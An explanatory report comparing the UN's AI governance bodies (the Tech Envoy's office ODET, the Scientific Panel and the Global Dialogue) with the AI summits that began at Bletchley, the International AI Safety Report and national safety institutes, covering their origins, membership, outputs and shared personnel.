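# The UN Tech Envoy and the AI Safety Summits, Safety Institutes and International AI Safety Report

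## The Tech Envoy's office and the bodies it deals with

Two sets of international institutions deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. One belongs to the United Nations and consists of an envoy for technology and his office, a scientific panel of 40 experts, and a yearly meeting on AI governance that every member state can attend. The other grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It includes the later summits, a scientific report on AI safety, and government institutes that test AI models. The two sets have different founders and members, but they share some people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the AI safety report and co-chairs the UN's panel.

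### The Tech Envoy and ODET

The Tech Envoy is the UN Secretary-General's envoy for technology and ranks as an Under-Secretary-General. The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of experts, suggested the post in June 2019. It said an envoy could look out for coming problems and provide "light-touch coordination" among governments, companies and civil society. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, adopted the suggestion in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* quotes his description of the job, which was to advise the UN's leadership on trends in technology and give outsiders a "first port of call" in a system of many agencies. The remit covered digital technology in general, not AI specifically.

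Guterres's first choice for the post was Fabrizio Hochschild, a veteran UN official from Chile, appointed on 22 January 2021 according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology* (2021). Within a week Guterres had put him on leave. Three women who had worked with Hochschild had complained of sexual harassment, AP reported in *New UN Tech Envoy on Leave After Harassment Allegations*; Hochschild said he would cooperate with the investigation. He did not return to the job, according to The Hill's *UN tech envoy out after investigation into workplace misconduct*. The UN had no permanent envoy at work for nearly a year and a half. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General with another full-time post in the UN's economic department, ran the office until July 2022, first as officer-in-charge and later as acting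 envoy.

In June 2022 Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, as Tech Envoy, and Gill still holds the post. He had been executive director and co-lead of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, so he had helped produce the report that proposed the job. His background is in arms control. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* says he helped secure agreed recommendations on AI in autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018.

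Gill headed the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology until the end of 2024. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, decided to turn it into the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which began work on 1 January 2025. Gill stayed on as its head, with the title Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The change gave the office a firmer basis because the member states themselves had decided on it, whereas a Secretary-General had created the original envoy post and, according to The Hill, outside donors had paid for it.

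The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Who we are* lists five parts of the office's mandate. ODET advises the UN's leadership on technology, promotes digital cooperation to governments and companies, and arranges policy discussions among them. It also coordinates the UN agencies' work on digital technology and helps carry out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which most of the UN's present AI work follows. The list does not include regulation. In a May 2026 talk reported by GeekWire (2026), Gill called AI governance a "sovereign decision" and said that the UN would not tell countries how to regulate. He offered a single "horizontal platform" where policymakers from all 193 countries could learn from one another, in place of separate conversations in bodies with narrow mandates.

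### How the UN came to have a panel and a dialogue

The UN's work on AI governance moved in steps, each of which produced something more lasting than the one before.

On 26 October 2023 Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for a twelve-month term to recommend how AI should be governed internationally. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members, including Gill, served in a personal capacity. The Advisory Body had no power to make decisions, and it disbanded when its work was done.

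The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The report based its argument for a larger UN role mainly on a count of which countries had joined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven countries of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, but none of the 29 in the group made up mainly of Western states.

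The figure shows that most poorer countries had no part in the agreements that rich countries were making about AI, but it is a weaker guide to whether they had any part in AI governance at all. The count excludes the UN's own AI texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Five of the seven initiatives it includes came from bodies with restricted membership, like the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, so countries outside those bodies had little chance of being counted. The other two were the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

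The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance, to meet twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to build up countries' capacity in AI
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- an AI office within the UN Secretariat

On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and it covers much besides AI, including internet access and data protection. In its section on AI, the member states committed to establish an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" within the UN and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These were the Advisory Body's first two recommendations.

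Other proposals reappear in looser form in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. It asks the Secretary-General to draw up voluntary financing options instead of setting up a global fund. It also requests a proposal for a new office, built out of the Tech Envoy's and covering all digital technology, instead of an AI office; this new office became ODET.

The Compact promised two new bodies but did not set their size, rules or start date. Member states left those to a further negotiation, which Spain and Costa Rica led and which took eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating both bodies. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and still wanted robust help with building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasized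 the panel's scientific independence. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long. It provides for:

- **The UN panel.** Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. They write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive": it can inform a government's choice but not tell the government what to choose.
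- **The Global Dialogue.** Governments and other interested groups meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The UN panel presents its report there. The two co-chairs of each meeting write a summary of it.

This is less than the Advisory Body had asked for. It wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and to let states voluntarily report serious AI incidents, but the resolution provides for one meeting a year and doesn't mention incidents. It also wanted quarterly digests and special reports on new risks, whereas the resolution lets the panel decide whether to write "thematic briefs". The General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the subject Gill had worked on as a disarmament ambassador. It also told the Secretary-General to staff them "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary donations.

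The agreement of August 2025 did not last long. When Guterres proposed 40 experts for the panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly appointed the 40 on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected only to the expert Russia had nominated.

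On 3 March the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as its co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The Global Dialogue then held its first working session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

Gill and ODET coordinate the panel's secretariat, which also draws staff from the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency) and UNESCO (its education, science and culture agency). The secretariat handles logistics and provides substantive help when the panel asks for it. It does not direct the science, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

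None of these arrangements is permanent. Guterres's successor takes office on 1 January 2027. Later that year, member states are due to review the Global Digital Compact, and resolution 79/325 allows them to decide then whether the panel and the Global Dialogue continue on their present terms. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) argues that much will depend on an earlier decision about how broad the review should be.

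### The institutions that came out of Bletchley

The British government held its summit on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on 1 and 2 November 2023, a week after Guterres launched the Advisory Body. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, recognising the risks of these models and undertaking to manage them together. UNRIC's *Secretary-General: AI governance must be in line with UN Charter* lists China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the signatories. Guterres spoke at the summit.

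Four things have come out of that meeting or grown up around it.

**The AI summits** began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They have no charter or permanent secretariat. A different government hosts each summit and sets its theme. The name had changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Impact Summit" by New Delhi.

**The International AI Safety Report** (the Safety Report) reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and on ways to reduce those risks. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD comments on the drafts. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the UN panel or the Advisory Body.

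**Safety institutes** are national government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The first was Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 26 October 2023. Verdict noted that Guterres announced the Advisory Body the same day. The institutes are the only bodies in either set that regularly examine the models themselves; the two scientific reports review other people's findings.

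**The institutes' network** links the safety institutes of different countries so that they can share methods and results. Governments agreed on it at the Seoul summit.

### Who can take part

The UN and summit initiatives have differed from the start in who could join. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which created the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and may send a delegation to the Dialogue. The host government decided whom to invite to the Bletchley summit. The Safety Report and the institutes' network also began among countries that had attended a summit by invitation, although the UN itself has been able to nominate someone to the report's Expert Advisory Panel.

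Although open to all states, the UN panel has only 40 places for 193 countries, so most have no national on it. The limit of two members per nationality keeps the leading AI powers from filling the panel. The United States and China have two members each, GeekWire reported, and Africa has seven.

The main dates of both lines are these:

| Date | UN | Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Launch of the Advisory Body (26 October) | Announcement of the British safety institute (26 October) |
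| November 2023 | | Bletchley Park summit and Declaration; decision to commission the Safety Report |
| May 2024 | | Seoul summit; agreement on the institutes' network |
| September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity* (19 September); Global Digital Compact (22 September) | |
| January 2025 | ODET replaces the envoy's old office | |
| February 2025 | | Paris summit |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 establishes the UN panel and the Global Dialogue | |
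| September 2025 | Ceremonial launch of the Global Dialogue in New York | |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's 40 members | New Delhi summit |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report; first working session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva | |
| 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York; review of the Global Digital Compact | |

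## The UN at the AI summits, and its own dialogue in Geneva

Guterres took part in all four AI summits for the UN, but the host governments chose the subject, invited the participants and led the work on the final texts. By the fourth summit, in New Delhi, the UN had its own scientific panel to talk about, and in July 2026 it held its own meeting in Geneva.

### Bletchley Park: the case for the UN Charter

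Guterres spoke on the second day of the Bletchley summit, 2 November 2023. He named three areas for action, according to UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). The first, the release of powerful models without enough guardrails or oversight, was the topic the British government had called the summit to discuss. The other two went well beyond that topic. He worried about long-term damage to jobs, cultural diversity and relations between states, and about AI widening inequalities that were already growing.

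Guterres argued for global oversight by pointing out that more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI already existed, many of them overlapping. They broadly agreed that AI should be reliable, transparent and accountable, and that people should be able to shut it down. But without global oversight, he said, the result would be incoherent and full of gaps. He wanted new solutions to start from the UN Charter of 1945 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, AFP reported in eNCA's *UN chief leads calls for 'united' response to AI threats*.

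The Charter is attractive because every member state has already accepted it, so nobody would have to negotiate first principles again. But it contains little guidance on the practical questions at Bletchley, and none on when a company should test a model or who should see the results.

The UN did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions that AI could help to achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals but does not mention the Advisory Body. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants welcomed the Advisory Body's "potential role" and saw room for its work to complement the scientific report they were planning. The summary is Britain's own account of the discussions, so it did not commit any other government.

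That scientific report was the summit's most lasting result for the UN. On 2 November the participating countries agreed to support what became the Safety Report, then called the "State of the Science" report. Bengio, its chair, already sat on the UN's scientific advisory board, which is separate from the Advisory Body on AI. The plan at this stage was for representatives of the participating countries to advise him, and it did not mention a UN nominee.

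On the same day, governments and AI companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. China had signed the Declaration, but the British did not invite it to the more sensitive talks on the second day, AFP reported. Guterres, by contrast, was offering a universal forum.

### Seoul and Paris: the UN enters the texts

Britain told Parliament that the next meeting would be a "mini virtual Summit" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The leaders' session of that meeting, the Seoul summit, took place by video on 21 May 2024, and Guterres joined it. He warned against a future in which a few people, or algorithms that nobody understands, control AI.

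Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, already a broader subject than Bletchley's. It also welcomes the talks on the Global Digital Compact, then under way in New York, and looks forward to the Advisory Body's final report. The UN again did not sign, but its work now appeared in a text that leaders had agreed, not just in a host's summary.

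The member states had adopted the Compact by the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Guterres spoke there in person and warned of a world divided between countries with AI and countries without it. The summit's final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, reaffirms the Compact's plan for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and calls for efforts to govern AI to complement one another and avoid duplication.

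The Paris statement gave the UN's plans the clearest support of any summit text. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which started the summits, did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States had signed the milder wording in Seoul.

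Some of the summit organisers were also working with the UN by then. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, co-chaired a meeting in Geneva on 10 July 2025 with an official from the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host the 2028 summit. The International Telecommunication Union's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025) describes the meeting. Despite the similar name, this was not the Global Dialogue, which did not yet exist.

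### New Delhi: Gill's argument that the two agendas fit together

The New Delhi summit opened the week after the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members. Guterres and Gill both attended. Gill told the Indian news agency ANI, in an interview published by Asianet Newsable, that "the complementarity between the summit's agenda and the UN's agenda is real." He expected the summit to speed up the UN's work.

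Gill connected the two in three ways:

- **Evidence.** Policy needs independent and neutral assessments of where AI is going, which is the UN panel's job.
- **Guardrails.** Countries need to cooperate on limits for a powerful technology, without throttling innovation.
- **Capacity.** Countries need the skills and institutions to use AI and to govern it. Gill mentioned a proposed global fund of up to $3 billion for the 80 or 90 countries most at risk of being left behind, and a network of training centres to which India had offered a centre.

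The summit and the UN were closest on the third. India had built its summit around AI's impact on people and economies, and Gill hoped it would end with a strong message on capacity. But he was speaking as a guest in India and had reason to present the two efforts as partners, and he described no formal channel for the summit's conclusions to reach the UN panel or the Global Dialogue.

Safety remained on the programme, with a session on the Safety Report on 20 February. Bengio said there that the most important change since 2025 was the rise of AI agents, which can work for hours or days with little supervision. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared her country's position on AI to its role in aviation. Singapore builds no aircraft, but it has a busy airport, so it has to care how others build and maintain them. Both remarks are in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level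 Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Teo's comparison is a good argument for the UN's position that countries which build no frontier models still need a say in the safety of those models.

The summits moved towards the UN's agenda between 2023 and 2026. Development was a side topic at Bletchley, where Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, but it was a main theme by New Delhi. The UN also moved closer to Bletchley's focus on the safety of frontier AI. In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres put safety first among his priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems".

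### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia. Four discussion groups covered AI's opportunities and effects, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

Tammsaar told the closing session that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 member states had registered. The co-chairs later reported more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers in their summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The lower figures are probably the better guide to attendance, since not everyone who registers turns up.

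Linda Bonyo, who runs the African technology-law organisation Lawyers Hub, told the closing plenary that visa refusals had kept out people she knew, including an AI worker. She estimated that taking part cost the average African participant €2,500 (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, transcript). Written contributions were easier to make, and more than half of them came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

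#### Did the Dialogue reach the 118 missing countries?

Guterres said at the opening that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. This was the first regular meeting devoted to AI that was open to every country, but UNESCO's members had already negotiated a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

The usual evidence that most countries had been left out is a figure from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* warned that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were missing from major discussions on AI governance. The number comes from the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which measured membership of seven initiatives, not presence at discussions in general, and predates the Paris and New Delhi summits.

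If all 163 delegations in Geneva represented UN member states, the Dialogue brought in most of the 118 members that had joined none of the seven initiatives. Only the other 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined any, so at least 88 of the delegations must have come from the 118.

Access to the meetings is only part of the problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models or to "participate meaningfully in their governance". The panel's co-chairs presented the report at the Dialogue.

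#### What the Dialogue could decide

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and produces no binding outputs, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. Tammsaar told delegates that the aim was to understand their differences better and find areas of agreement, not to eliminate the differences.

Austria's state secretary wanted a binding global framework and argued that voluntary guidelines were not enough. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance" and said that a single model for all countries would be neither realistic nor fair.

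Guterres used his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, to launch a proposal that needed no vote. His AI Child Safety Pledge has three rules for companies whose systems children can reach:

1. Test the system specifically for children's safety, with independent oversight, before deploying it.
2. Never allow it to generate sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images.
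3. When a child shows signs of distress, stop the system and connect the child to human support.

He also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

#### What the speakers made of the AI summits

When Guterres described how AI had reached the top of the UN's agenda, he cited the work of UN agencies, the Advisory Body, the Compact and the panel, but not the AI summits, though he had attended them. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's AI for Good platform as foundations for the Dialogue. He did not name the summits either, but he announced that Germany would set up its own safety institute.

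In the closing panel, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, said that the UN could connect with "different summits", the G7 and the G20, and serve as a reference point for them. Its advantage, he said, was the legitimacy that comes from having all countries as members. López also said that the Dialogue's task was to connect existing efforts, not to replace them.

A co-chair of the discussion group on safe and trustworthy AI made a more specific proposal to link the evidence gathered by the UN panel, the Safety Report and the institutes' network. She also counted the AI summits' pledges among the commitments that countries could build on, and suggested that the Dialogue might be the place to bring them together.

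#### What came out of it

The formal result was the co-chairs' summary, published in September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
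- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should complement one another.

Few governments, if any, would object to any of these. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as Joris de Mooij notes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). States would have to settle these questions before the UN could do much more than host a discussion.

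### How the two kinds of meeting compare

| | AI summits | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Countries, companies and others invited by the host | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| **Frequency** | Irregular: four between November 2023 and February 2026 | Once a year, for up to two days |
| **Subject** | Frontier safety at first, later also innovation and development | Non-military AI, including development, safety and human rights |
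| **Output** | Declarations that governments choose whether to sign, and voluntary commitments by companies | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| **Next meeting** | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |

Neither the summit declarations nor the Global Dialogue's summary is legally binding, but each government has to decide whether to sign a declaration. The United States and Britain publicly refused to do so in Paris. Delegations to the Global Dialogue don't face that choice because the co-chairs are responsible for the summary. This probably makes it easier for countries that disagree to attend, but their attendance reveals little about what they would accept.

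A summit host that chooses its guests can also negotiate with the companies it invites. At Bletchley, the companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Guterres, by contrast, appealed to companies in general with his child safety pledge, and had no agreement from them to announce in his speech.

Neither kind of meeting is fast. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told the closing panel in Geneva that AI was already changing every quarter and would soon change every month. He thought governance on a yearly cycle would be a problem.

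The next Dialogue has a harder task than the first, because governments in this process will have to agree on something for the first time, not just take part in a discussion. The General Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, which co-hosted the second AI summit. Besides running the meeting, they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, de Mooij writes. These understandings will go into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

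The Swiss government will hold its AI summit seven weeks after the Dialogue and about three months before that review. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is helping to shape it, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi, Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced the summit and said it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported. If it does, the summit and the UN's talks will address much the same question in the same few months.

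## How the UN panel and the Safety Report are made, and what links them

The UN panel and the Safety Report both summarise other people's research on AI for governments and leave policy recommendations to others. They differ in who chooses the authors, who comments on the drafts and who is responsible for the final text.

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Agreement among governments at Bletchley | General Assembly resolution |
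| **Authors** | More than 30 writers, led by Bengio | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly from the Secretary-General's list |
| **Subject** | General-purpose AI; since 2026, only risks at the frontier | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| **Comments on drafts** | Outside specialists, governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Wider outside consultation planned after the preliminary report |
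| **Last word** | Bengio | The members, by broad consensus |
| **Support** | British government | UN resources; Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| **Secretariat** | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal institute Bengio founded | ODET, with staff from other UN bodies |
| **Timing** | May 2024 (interim), January 2025, February 2026 | Yearly; preliminary report in July 2026, next report due for May 2027 |

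### The Safety Report

Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the Safety Report, and he has ultimate responsibility for it. The governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel can criticise a draft but cannot veto it. For the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate.

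The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make many of the models the report discusses. None of the writers lists an AI developer as an employer.

Under the procedures, the writers should try to reach consensus but can record dissenting views where differences remain, according to the British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The interim report had a section called "Differing views".

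That interim report came out in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley, with 75 contributors. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thanked the Expert Advisory Panel for helping to set the report's scope at the start and for commenting on the full draft. The nominees therefore had some influence over both what the report covered and how it did so.

The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 contributors. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) opens with a note, added because OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, after the writing ended on 5 December 2024. The model did far better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning, so the report was already out of date on an important point when it was published. Later in 2025 the team published a shorter "First Key Update"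 on capabilities and their implications for risk.

The second full edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio explained in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of others, including the UN panel. The panel was therefore already influencing the Safety Report's scope before it had held its first meeting.

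The United States is missing from the 2026 edition's list of governments that nominated advisers. It had nominated a Commerce Department official for each earlier version.

A third edition of the Safety Report is less certain than the UN panel's next report. The Safety Report has followed the AI summit calendar, with the interim version ready for Seoul, the first edition for Paris and the second for New Delhi. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be the natural occasion for a third, but that depends on governments, especially Britain's, continuing to support the work. The UN panel's mandate requires a report every year. Its members serve until 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

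### The UN panel

The UN took applications for the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* explains that ODET, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Guterres then sent a list of 40 to the General Assembly. Gill told journalists that the candidates were chosen for their recognised expertise in AI, and that geography and gender balance were also considered (UN News (2026)). ODET, which helped with this selection, now coordinates the panel's secretariat.

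The list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The limit of two members per nationality spreads the places widely, but members do not always work in the country they are listed under. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that eight of the 40 hold posts at universities in the United States, although the UN lists only two of them as American. The members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, and the member from Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon.

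The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with Russia, China and America's European allies in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two countries abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position, so "117 to 2" makes support look closer to universal than it was. The missing votes are weak evidence of opposition, though, because delegations miss votes for many reasons.

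The panel then had very little time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says the work took three months from the first meeting in March, and involved a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half", though she was probably counting only the drafting.

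The panel's preliminary report shows some signs of haste. Its executive summary says "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The chapter on the economy correctly says that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. An outside reviewer might well have caught the error. The Safety Report's reviewers see a full draft before publication, whereas the panel says its wider consultation with outside experts will build on the preliminary report.

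The panel also had to interpret the General Assembly's ban on military subjects. It left out autonomous weapons and the military side of the misuse of chemical and biological technology. It still included such misuse by people outside governments, listing it among the areas where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. So the panel can examine whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army make one.

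The secretariat included ODET's own staff, three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs, most of them from UN agencies and the UN's human rights office. The three from the university answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The UN introduced this arrangement to protect the panel's independence.

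### The people who worked on both

Gill held the UN's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel for both the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The British government's list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* still included him on 4 July 2025, when planning for the 2026 edition was well under way. That edition lists the UN among the bodies that nominated an adviser but does not name the person. For at least a year, Gill was commenting on the Safety Report while his office worked towards a UN panel on much the same subject.

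Bengio has more influence over the Safety Report than over the UN panel's work. He is responsible for everything in the report, but he co-chairs the panel with Ressa and needs broad agreement among its 40 members.

Four other members of the UN panel had worked on the Safety Report:

- **Balaraman Ravindran**, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the interim report and the 2025 edition, and was still on the list in July 2025.
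- **Hoda Heidari**, of Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the writers of the interim report and the 2025 edition.
- **Teresa Ludermir**, of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, was a senior adviser to all three versions.
- **Bernhard Schölkopf**, a German specialist in machine learning, was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions.

Five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, are among the Safety Report's named writers and advisers. That is enough for the panel to know the report's methods and findings well, but the other 35 members are not named in either role.

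### The evidence dilemma, from one report to the other

The UN panel relies on the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main points about governance, including that, without independent testing, the public largely has to trust developers' goodwill, and that existing governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient. It cites the report under two reference numbers, 10 and 21, apparently by mistake. It also cites the First Key Update on the possibility that AI could help private actors create biological threats.

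The "evidence dilemma" is the idea that spread most visibly. In his January 2025 note on o3, Bengio wrote that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence. According to the 2026 edition, acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Five months later the dilemma appeared in the UN panel's executive summary and again at the start of its chapter on governance, with a citation to the Safety Report. In the panel's version, policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it they may be too late. The panel also mentions the alternative of deciding now with "insufficient scientific grounding", but leaves out the Safety Report's reason why that could be risky, which is that a bad rule can be hard to get rid of.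 The shorter version therefore makes a stronger case for acting soon than the original. Ressa was more balanced at the launch, warning that governments can fail either by waiting for evidence or by acting without any.

The second report took the dilemma from the first, and the same man helped to lead both. A government official who finds it in both reports should therefore not count it as a conclusion that two scientific bodies reached independently.

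The UN panel's own contribution is to ask whom the existing evidence describes. Most of it comes from rich countries and from uses of AI in English. For example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. A government in Africa or South Asia has to guess which of these findings, if either, applies to its own workers. The dilemma is worse for such a government than the Safety Report suggests, because the evidence may both arrive late and describe another country.

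The panel's other additions are mostly on subjects that the 2026 Safety Report leaves out or treats more briefly:

- **Languages.** People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
- **Children.** An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. The panel plans to consider a separate brief on child safety.
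- **Culture.** AI systems carry mainly English-speaking and northern assumptions, which can marginalise people who do not share them.
- **The economy.** One forecast has AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In another scenario output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

It also gives more space to benefits. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and the panel attributes the success partly to a network of clinics that could treat the patients.

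This breadth leaves less room for depth. The UN panel covers topics from crop forecasts to cyberattacks in fewer than 50 pages before its references, while the 2026 Safety Report has more than 150 pages on a narrower subject.

### How independent is the UN panel?

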